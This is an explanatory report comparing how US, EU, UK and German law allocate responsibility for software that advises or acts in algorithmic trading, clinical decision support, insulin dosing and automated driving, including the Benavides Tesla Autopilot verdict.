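These duties will apply to AI agents that investment firms use for trading, and they may be the most demanding rules such agents face. ESMA notes that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable. A firm can explain a pricing formula much more easily than a language model's choice of price.

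### Bought-in software and clients' orders

RTS 6 is clearer about who is responsible than the rules that apply when a client brings their own assistant. An investment firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains fully responsible for meeting the standard, and must know enough about the software to do so. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend the software without the supplier's consent. Where a firm cannot check a technical requirement itself, it may rely on a contractual commitment from the supplier, but it still answers to the regulator if the supplier does not honour that commitment. If the supplier is outside the EU and has no EU authorisation as an investment firm, the EU firm is solely responsible for compliance.

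With direct electronic access, a client sends orders to a venue electronically under a firm's trading code. The firm must vet the client and run every order through its own pre-trade controls, separate from any the client has. Only the firm may set or change the limits in those controls. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the firm providing access is solely responsible for the client's compliance with the trading rules. For example, if a commodity company without an investment firm licence connects an AI agent to an exchange through a bank's access, the bank must be able to block the agent's orders, even though it neither built the agent nor chose its strategy.

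The position is less clear when one firm generates an order and another executes it. In *Algorithmic trading* (2016), ESMA advised that a firm that only passes a client's order to another firm is not engaged in algorithmic trading just because the second firm uses algorithms. In the 2026 briefing, ESMA regards a firm as engaged in algorithmic trading, and responsible under RTS 6, if it executes an order initiated by another market participant's algorithm.

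Read broadly, this could make a broker responsible under RTS 6 for orders that a customer's AI agent generates. The law firm CMS writes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that it is unclear how the idea would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. A broker can limit the size and price of incoming orders, but it can hardly test an agent it has never seen and that the customer may replace at any time.

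### The American rule at the gateway

The United States avoids much of the argument over definitions by placing controls where orders enter an exchange or similar trading system. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires a broker with access to such a system to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The controls must operate before an order reaches the market, and the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, with narrow exceptions.

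The rule ended "naked" access, in which customers sent orders under a broker's name without going through any of the broker's checks. The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

This rule applies equally whether a person or a machine chose the terms. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff said that brokers need the controls for all orders, including manual ones. A trader who types 500,000 instead of 50,000 is subject to the same limit as a program with a faulty loop. The staff allow manual checks only for an order that involves no electronic system before execution, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person.

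Some firms objected that the rule covered activities much less risky than naked access. The SEC replied that brokers face the risks whenever they trade on an exchange, for themselves or for customers, including the risk of orders that go wrong through "computer malfunction or human error". It also rejected a proposal to make the exchanges responsible for some of the checks. Brokers may use an exchange's tools, but they must control those tools and investigate whether they work. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that failed to meet these requirements, some because they did not understand how a vendor's controls worked and others because they let a trading system set their financial limits.

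A rule at the gateway works only as well as the firm applies it. The market access rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded they complied. According to the SEC (2013), that review consisted largely of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

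In practice, the American and European approaches are closer than their starting points suggest. The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking adequate procedures for installing code and responding to incidents, which RTS 6 addresses in its rules on testing and changes. ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have some controls against erroneous orders, though not the full set in RTS 6.

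For an AI agent that advises in one session and trades in the next, the American starting point is more practical because the broker does not have to establish whether the agent or the customer set the price, which may be impossible to tell from the order alone. The EU's testing duties are still worth having, because a limit at the gateway catches an error only after the software has made it.

However, neither set of controls can detect a trade that doesn't suit the client. If an assistant put the money for the client's new roof into shares, the order would pass every check as long as it was small, correctly priced, covered by the client's funds and sent only once.

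## Whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning

Controls on trading orders leave someone else to judge whether a trade suits the client. In medicine, a doctor or nurse usually judges whether a treatment suits the patient, and US law relies on them to do so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software for diagnosing or treating disease as medical devices, like scanners and insulin pumps. But software that only advises health professionals can fall outside this regulation if they can check the basis for its advice.

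This test improves on a plain distinction between advice and action because it depends on whether the person acting on the advice can catch a mistake. A doctor who can see that a program overlooked a patient's kidney disease can reject the drug it suggested, while one who sees only the drug's name must either trust the program or redo its work. Checking takes training and time, so the exemption does not cover software for patients or, as the FDA reads it, software for urgent decisions.

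### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US statute on food, drugs and devices. It covers clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Such software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four criteria in the section. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency reads them:

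| Criterion | What the software must do | Meets this criterion | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Uses one glucose result from the patient's record | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. Information | Display, analyse or print medical information | Uses symptoms, diagnoses and clinical guidelines | Uses raw genetic variants from a sequencing machine |
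| 3. Recommendation | Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Ranks the treatment options for glaucoma | Sounds an alarm for sepsis |
| 4. Independent review | Let the professional review the basis, so that they need not rely mainly on the software | Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies |

"Recommendation" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. A sepsis alarm has no effect until someone responds to it, but the FDA treats it as a directive and therefore as a device function.

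A developer normally decides whether its own software meets the criteria, since software that is not a device needs no submission to the FDA. Software that fails them can still be sold, but as a regulated device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and has put most AI-enabled devices in class II, which is for moderate risk. These usually reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. All device makers also have general duties, such as reporting harmful incidents.

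The input criterion only partly follows from the idea that a professional should be able to check the advice. In one of the FDA's paired examples, a program suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. If the same program also analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose a bacterial infection, the FDA regulates it. A doctor can compare the first version's inputs with the patient's record but would struggle to tell whether the second version had read the light measurements correctly.

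A program that lists possible diagnoses from an X-ray is still a device, even though a radiologist can look at the same image. Congress seems to have preserved an older boundary here, as the FDA notes that it has regulated such products for many years. The boundary can also be hard to locate. The agency treats a single measurement as information and repeated measurements as a pattern, but it acknowledges a continuum between them. In its examples, a lung patient's average daily step count can be an acceptable input, while hourly pulse and oxygen readings cannot.

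### Directives and urgent decisions

The FDA says the recommendation criterion covers software that informs or influences a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. Software that gives a list of options, even a ranked one, meets the criterion, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment does not, because it has made the choice the professional was supposed to make.

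This reading depends heavily on presentation. A busy doctor may simply take the first drug on a ranked list, and a program that shows one drug with reasons may prompt more thought than a program that shows five drugs without reasons. A developer could also turn a directive into a list by adding a weak alternative. Directiveness, or how strongly an output pushes its reader towards one act, is a reasonable concern, but counting the options is a poor way to measure it.

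Software for urgent decisions fails the independent review criterion for a different reason. In another pair of examples, a program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not regulate this program, but it regulates one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, even if the inputs are identical. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), slides from an FDA presentation, the 24-hour version fails the independent review criterion. A doctor has time to look into a long-term risk estimate before prescribing a statin, but a patient who may have a heart attack tonight needs a decision at once.

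The FDA does not specify how much time is enough. Two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), note in their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that a developer cannot tell which prediction period would require review. The FDA's other examples help only a little. It tolerates software that estimates a lung transplant patient's risk of death over 90 days, but it remains unclear whether a prediction for the next week or month would require review.

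The FDA's reasoning relies on automation bias, which the agency expects to increase under time pressure. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's analysis, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency supports its concern with a single aerospace paper from 2004. That paper is weak evidence, but the point about time needs little, because nobody can study the basis for a stroke alert and also act on it within a few minutes. Since the consequence is regulatory review and not prohibition, it makes sense to require more testing of software whose errors the user is less likely to catch.

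The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where a professional follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Even without time pressure, reviewing the basis for a recommendation helps only with errors of commission. If a program fails to flag a dangerous drug combination, the doctor has no recommendation to review. Drug interaction alerts are nevertheless among the FDA's standard examples of software that can go unregulated.

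### A single answer, at the FDA's discretion

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a risk score, or if it gave one specific answer instead of a list or full information. According to the law firm Covington, developers apparently had to offer several options as a result, even where only one was medically sound.

Under the 2026 version, the FDA tolerates a single recommendation if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other three criteria. This change applies to both the antibiotic suggestion and the long-term cardiovascular risk score. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and its own antibiotic example fits the phrase only loosely, because doctors can often choose among several reasonable antibiotics for the same infection.

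However, the FDA did not change its reading of the statute. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the recommendation criterion and is legally a device. The FDA has only announced that it does not intend to enforce the rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. Cooley describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device", but in the guidance the FDA uses that term only for software that meets all four criteria.

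Gonzalez and Newberger see no clear reason for this approach, since the FDA could have read the criterion more broadly. They point out that the agency remains free to end its enforcement discretion. This criticism is substantial because software that meets all four criteria has much firmer protection. To bring such software back under regulation, the government must find that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and issue a final order after notice and a comment period. Ending enforcement discretion may take only another revision of the guidance, and the FDA made the 2026 revision without asking for public comment. A company that builds a product around a single recommendation therefore depends on a policy that a later commissioner could reverse.

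In the policy's favour, the FDA can respond quickly if single-answer tools turn out to harm patients. Gonzalez and Newberger themselves worry that unvalidated risk scores could do so.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias, along with most of what it had written about urgency, from the recommendation criterion to the independent review criterion. Covington says this changes little in practice, as do Gonzalez and Newberger, because urgent software was a device before and remains one. The new placement is more logical, though, because a warning that a patient may be having a stroke can be an ordinary recommendation, but the doctor has no time to check it.

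### What the clinician needs to see

For software to meet the independent review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how its developers built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include the relevant facts about the individual patient and flag anything missing.

Two examples in the guidance show how much a program's status depends on what it discloses. A program that ranks approved cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies meets the criterion because it supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each, and identifies those that best match the patient's diagnosis and demographics. Another program ranks approved depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because it leaves out the full reports and doesn't identify the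 closest matches.

The agency applies the same approach to software trained on data. It describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails despite its large training set because the doctor can't see which information it took from the record, which variables influenced its suggestion, or whether the developers tested it on separate data from a comparable population.

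These requirements concern the basis for a recommendation, which is not quite the same as the software's reasoning, and the difference matters for language models. If a model recommends a drug and cites a guideline, the doctor can read the guideline and compare it with the patient's record, but can't tell whether the model's written explanation describes how it reached the answer. That may be acceptable when the guideline is enough to support the recommendation, but much less so when the recommendation depends on ten facts about an unusual patient and no guideline covers the combination.

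The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that a product's labelling might describe, and Covington notes that the guidance does not address chatbots for clinicians. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested two popular general-purpose language models and found that they readily produced non-exempt decision support, the kind the FDA would regulate as a device.

The criterion is also weak because it depends on whether the maker intends the software to let doctors check its reasoning, and doctors may not do the checking. If a hospital bought the cancer program, gave its doctors six minutes per patient and found that none of them ever opened a study, the software would still meet the criterion. In *Vartuli*, the court looked at how the seller told customers to use the trading signals. A similar inquiry here would at least catch a vendor that supplies the studies but advertises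 that doctors need not read them.

### Advice to patients

The recommendation criterion covers only advice to health professionals, who the FDA says include licensed nurses, pharmacists and social workers as well as doctors. Software that gives patients or their carers recommendations about treating a disease is therefore a device, even if it clearly shows the basis for them. In one of the guidance's examples, software calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal from their blood sugar, the carbohydrates they plan to eat and their expected exercise. This software fails the recommendation criterion because its user is a patient, and the independent review criterion because the decision is urgent.

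The patient makes the final decision in this example, as the investor does when software displays "sell these shares". US device law gives that decision little weight, presumably because most patients lack the training to spot a wrong dose. This seems right for insulin, but too strict for simpler tools and for patients who have managed a condition for decades. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk patient software. According to Covington, the agency's drafts before 2022 would have done the same for some decision support for patients, but the final version dropped this.

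Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive, although a patient can ask one for an insulin dose. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, but it does not settle which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

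### Rule 11 in the EU

The EU regulates software that gives medical advice even if a professional can check that advice. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must normally approve the maker's evidence or quality system before the product is sold. Makers of most class I products can declare conformity themselves.

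The FDA lists drug interaction alerts as software that can go unregulated. But in *Snitem* (2017), decided under the EU's earlier device rules, the Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering in order to detect interactions and excessive doses. The court held this even though the software had no direct effect on the patient's body.

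Rule 11 draws on a matrix that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that includes the FDA and the European Commission, published in 2014. The matrix combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role of the software's output, and category IV carries the highest risk:

| Patient's condition | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
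|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software informs care if it offers background or options. It drives care if it guides the next step, for instance by identifying which patients need a scan first. The FDA's guidance refers developers to this framework for thinking about risk, but the agency doesn't use it to decide which software is a device.

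The wording of Rule 11 is stricter than the matrix because it considers only the harm that a decision could cause. A literal reading puts software that lists treatment options for an aggressive cancer in class III, because a wrong choice could kill the patient. The matrix puts the same software in category II because it only informs care for a critical condition, and the EU's non-binding guidance on the rule translates that category into class IIa. The guidance thus takes directiveness into account, but it never places software that informs medical decisions below class IIa.

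In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules to reword Rule 11 and allow some software into a lower class. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, and the 2017 wording applies until a revision takes effect.

The EU's approach has the advantage of not depending on an attentive doctor. A faulty guideline tool can affect thousands of patients before anyone notices a pattern, and an assessment before sale has some chance of catching the fault. But a small developer must pay for that assessment even when its program only matches a diagnosis to a published guideline, which a doctor could do in a minute. For tools that simple, the American exemption seems better, provided doctors actually check. Evidence is most needed for software that weighs many facts in ways a doctor can't easily follow, and Rule 11 requires it.

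### Software that doses insulin or screens eyes

American and European regulators also allow medical software to act or decide without a clinician, but they require evidence of how well it performs.

Automated insulin dosing is the clearest example of action. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts where the level is heading, and a pump delivers more or less insulin. The patient doesn't approve these adjustments, many of which happen during sleep. In 2024 the FDA cleared SmartAdjust, the first such technology for people with type 2 diabetes, through the 510(k) route. The FDA reports that in the study behind the decision, participants' blood sugar control was better than before the study, with no serious adverse events related to the technology. This before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the software's effect from that of closer attention during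 a study, but it does measure what happens when the software acts.

US rules also require this type of controller to record the commands it issues, malfunctions and lost connections, so that someone can reconstruct what went wrong. The United States puts the controller in class II. In the EU, a separate classification rule puts closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment accordingly, in class III. So although the EU regulates both advice and action, it treats some kinds of action more strictly.

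Autonomous eye screening automates the decision instead. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic and produces a result of either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. No clinician needs to interpret the images. The output is strictly a recommendation, because a person must still make the appointment, but a patient with a negative result may go home without any doctor having looked at the photographs.

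In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss about 25 of them and unnecessarily refer about 84 others. A clinic can compare those numbers with its existing arrangements, under which many patients may never see a specialist.

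IDx-DR cannot qualify for the clinical decision support exemption because it analyses images and gives a specific result that nobody is expected to review. The FDA could still authorise it because its task was narrow enough to test. Testing is probably a safer basis for relying on software than a doctor's theoretical ability to check it, but it only works where the developer can say in advance what the software will do and for whom.

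The word "autonomous" in product descriptions can be misleading. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) uses it for an app that sends insulin dose adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject their own insulin. The FDA regulates both this app and SmartAdjust, but only SmartAdjust delivers insulin and can change a dose while the patient is asleep.

### Does UpDoc count as generative AI?

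UpDoc, another insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is central to a disagreement over whether the FDA has authorised generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) in a medical device. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The company, also called UpDoc, announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and described itself as a developer of agentic AI (UpDoc, 2026). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* links the announcement to K253281 and reports the company's claim that the app is the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients.

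The US government disagrees. After the FDA published its discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The Congressional Research Service had reached a similar conclusion on 10 June, but its conclusion carries less weight because it came before UpDoc's announcement.

The clearance documents explain much of the disagreement. The FDA (2025) classified UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, substantially equivalent to an older insulin product called d-Nav. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by typing, speaking or chatting with a component called the UpDoc Agent, and the software calculates their instructions from the clinician's settings. If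 a patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The documents don't mention a language model. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also requires that the changes it approved in advance preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, concludes that a language model probably handles the conversation and passes structured facts to a fixed dosing program. It bases this partly on the manufacturer's patents and on 2024 reports that the manufacturer's technology used GPT-4 and other models. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the same design. Innolitics was not certain, however, whether the June announcement referred to K253281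 or to a newer clearance.

UpDoc therefore probably contains generative AI, but its clearance, K253281, is poor evidence that the FDA has approved generative AI for medical decisions. The company and the government can both be right if the company counts any cleared product that contains a language model, while the government counts only devices whose reviewed medical function depends on one. The government's method is more informative about the line between recommendation and action, because UpDoc's language model apparently cannot choose a dose.

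The agent may still affect the dose by recording a reading incorrectly. Suppose the clinician's rule adds two units of insulin whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130, but withholds any increase if one reading is below 70. The patient's readings are 150, 150 and 60, so the dose should not rise. If the patient says "sixty" and the agent records 160, the average becomes 153 and the fixed program, following the rule, adds two units for someone whose blood sugar is already too low. The FDA's summary describes tests of the software and of whether patients could use it safely, but it describes no clinical studies and gives no rate for errors of this kind.

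## Who is driving an automated vehicle

The driver of a moving car cannot take a few minutes to check a program's advice, as a doctor often can. Lane-keeping software adjusts the steering many times a second without anyone's approval, so it acts rather than recommends. Even so, if a person must watch the road while the software works, traffic law generally treats the software as an aid and the person as the driver.

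Responsibility depends on who performs the task of driving, and it moves when the performer changes. This is partly for practical reasons, since nobody can approve steering corrections one at a time at 110 km/h. A person either supervises the whole drive or contributes very little to it. The other reason is fairness. If the law lets a commuter read a book while the car drives, penalizing the commuter when the car runs a red light would punish someone who broke no rule. It would also do nothing to improve the software, whereas the company behind the system can correct the fault in every car it has sold.

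### What each level leaves to the human

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. The levels are easiest to understand by what the human must still do:

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
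| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the system at once |
| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | Stay ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself if necessary | Nothing while the system drives |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing while the system drives |

Automatic emergency braking can stop a car without the driver's approval, but it is level 0 because it intervenes only briefly, so physical action alone does not determine a system's level. The largest legal step is from level 2 to level 3, although the two cars may look the same from outside, holding the same lane at the same speed. SAE counts watching for hazards and responding to them as part of driving, and this part moves from the person to the system at level 3.

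In a level 2 car, the machine can set every steering angle, but the system still counts as driver assistance because a human supervises it. ESMA takes nearly the opposite approach to trading, where an order is algorithmic if a machine sets even one price, however closely a trader studies it. The level 2 classification is reasonable if the human is really supervising, and much of the dispute over these systems is about whether that is the case.

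### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets detailed legal rules for the change of driver. A vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it is designed for a feature to drive it autonomously and that feature can do so safely and legally on roads. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A level 2 system fails the test, however well it steers, because a person must monitor it and be ready to intervene.

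Ministers must also write a statement of safety principles. These must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. That is safer than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

Each authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, the company that puts it forward for approval. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the entity may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership between them, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle still meets the test. If the car can drive itself for only part of a journey, the "user-in-charge" is the person inside who could take control but is not doing so. A car that needs no such person must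 have a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

Suppose a commuter's car has a self-driving feature authorised for motorways. The commuter joins the motorway, switches the feature on and opens a book. If the car then speeds or drifts into another lane, the commuter commits no offence arising from the way it drives, but remains responsible for other matters, such as worn tyres or a child without a seat belt.

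Before the exit, the car issues a transition demand, which the road safety body PACTS defines in *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) as a timed demand that the user take control. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take over. Meanwhile, the car must keep driving safely, and it must deal safely with a user who never responds. The commuter's immunity ends when the period does, even if they have not taken control.

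If the car speeds, the regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but the company does not take on the commuter's criminal liability. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays an injured person first and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This arrangement makes sense because a speeding ticket would have little effect on a company whose software drives 10,000 cars, while an order to correct the software would affect all of them.

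The Act also restricts marketing. Ministers can reserve particular words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and a company commits an offence if it promotes a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think the car can safely drive itself.

Most of this scheme does not yet operate, so for now a British motorist who reads a book at the wheel has no immunity. Carrilho (2026) gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation in a guide on Net Zero Compare. The safety principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). A separate permit route for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that it was still unused that September. London's first robotaxi service, which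 offers Wayve's cars on Uber, runs under private hire licences that require a human driver.

### Operating domains and the time to take over

The handover of responsibility depends on the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. The UK Act requires each authorisation to specify where and in what circumstances a feature may be used, and how the user switches it on and off, as 39 Essex Chambers explain in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A company can test a car on dry motorways below a certain speed and accept responsibility for how it drives there, but it could hardly do the same for every type of road and all weather.

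The domain also makes many handovers predictable. A car that may drive itself only on motorways can locate its exit in advance. At 110 km/h, a demand issued 3 km before the exit gives the commuter more than a minute and a half to take over. Sudden fog or an unmapped building site leaves much less time.

Researchers have measured how long people need to take back control from an automated vehicle, mostly using driving simulators. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h covers about 80 metres. People responded faster in urgent situations, and more slowly if they were holding a device or had been looking away from the road.

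The average response time is a poor basis for a legal deadline to resume control, because slow drivers need protection too. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent. They took between about 2 and nearly 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been monitoring the car and 6.1 when they had been reading. At 110 km/h, the slowest would have travelled almost 800 metres before taking over.

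A driver can have a hand on the wheel without being fully in control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation ended. Some of them would have legally counted as the driver while they were still driving worse than usual.

Under UN Regulation 157, the international standard for level 3 lane-keeping systems, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take over before the car starts to stop itself. That is long enough for the typical person in these experiments but not for the slowest. A level 3 car therefore needs a safe way to stop without help, however long its warning is. The legal deadline may also need to be longer than the technical one, since a driver who takes over after nine seconds may need another half a minute to drive normally.

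### Germany's technical supervisor and California's permits

Germany has allowed level 3 driving since 2017. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over when the car signals or when circumstances make the need obvious. A 2021 law also allowed driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved.

Each of these vehicles must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. If a lorry blocks the lane and the car can only pass by crossing a solid line, the car stops and proposes the manoeuvre, and the supervisor checks the situation and approves it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously and does not become its driver by approving a manoeuvre.

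Germany's approval step is unusual because the vehicle drives itself in ordinary traffic, requests human approval for exceptions, and can override the person's answer on safety grounds. German law also continues to hold the vehicle's registered keeper liable for injuries without proof of fault and requires insurance, so a victim does not have to prove whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake.

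California regulates the company instead. Its vehicle code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human's active physical control or monitoring, so level 2 systems fall outside the permit scheme. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and use by the public. For public use, the manufacturer must state the operating domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to *DMV Latest News*, which also lists a January 2026 consultation on revised rules for light and heavy vehicles.

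Even with a permit holder, traffic enforcement had a gap because California had not adapted every rule that assumed a human driver. In September 2025, years after the state decided to allow driverless cars, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

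### The Benavides verdict

Level 2 systems are a hard case for the performer test because the person has little to do most of the time but remains the driver. The clearest example is a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not brake or give an audible warning. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and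 Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee admitted he understood driving was his job. In its manual, Tesla told owners to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, and only while paying full attention. But the software let him use it on a two-lane rural road. It had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for inattention, and he often restored Autopilot by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. He had already done this once on the day of the crash.

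The two sides disagreed about who should enforce the operating domain. Tesla argued that at level 2 the driver decides when the system is appropriate. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented its use on unsuitable roads and monitored drivers more effectively. Federal accident investigators had recommended both measures to carmakers after investigating a fatal 2016 Tesla crash.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share is roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds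 $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also warns that a car programmed to brake for objects outside its lane might brake needlessly and be hit from behind.

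The point about braking is fair, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. The Chamber's argument about road limits is weaker. Autopilot already capped its speed on roads that were not highways, so the car could evidently identify at least some of the roads where Tesla told owners not to use Autosteer. Restricting where Autopilot worked might not have saved Benavides Leon, but it seems to have been possible with the technology of 2019.

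The verdict is consistent with the SAE levels, because the jury still assigned most of the fault to the person who was supposed to be watching. But it suggests that a company can be liable for making supervision likely to fail, even if the supervisor is legally the driver. The federal road safety agency had criticised Autopilot on similar grounds, describing a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority".

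It is less certain how much this helps other victims. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that drivers have been the victims in most fatal Autopilot crashes. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault would receive nothing.

### When the maker chooses the level

A broader objection is that the levels let a company choose its liability by choosing a label. An SAE level describes how the maker intends people to use a system. The same software could be level 2 if the maker tells drivers to watch the road, and level 3 if it tells them they may look away until alerted to take over. Level 2 leaves most of the responsibility with the driver, so a company has a reason to use that label with regulators and a higher one with customers.

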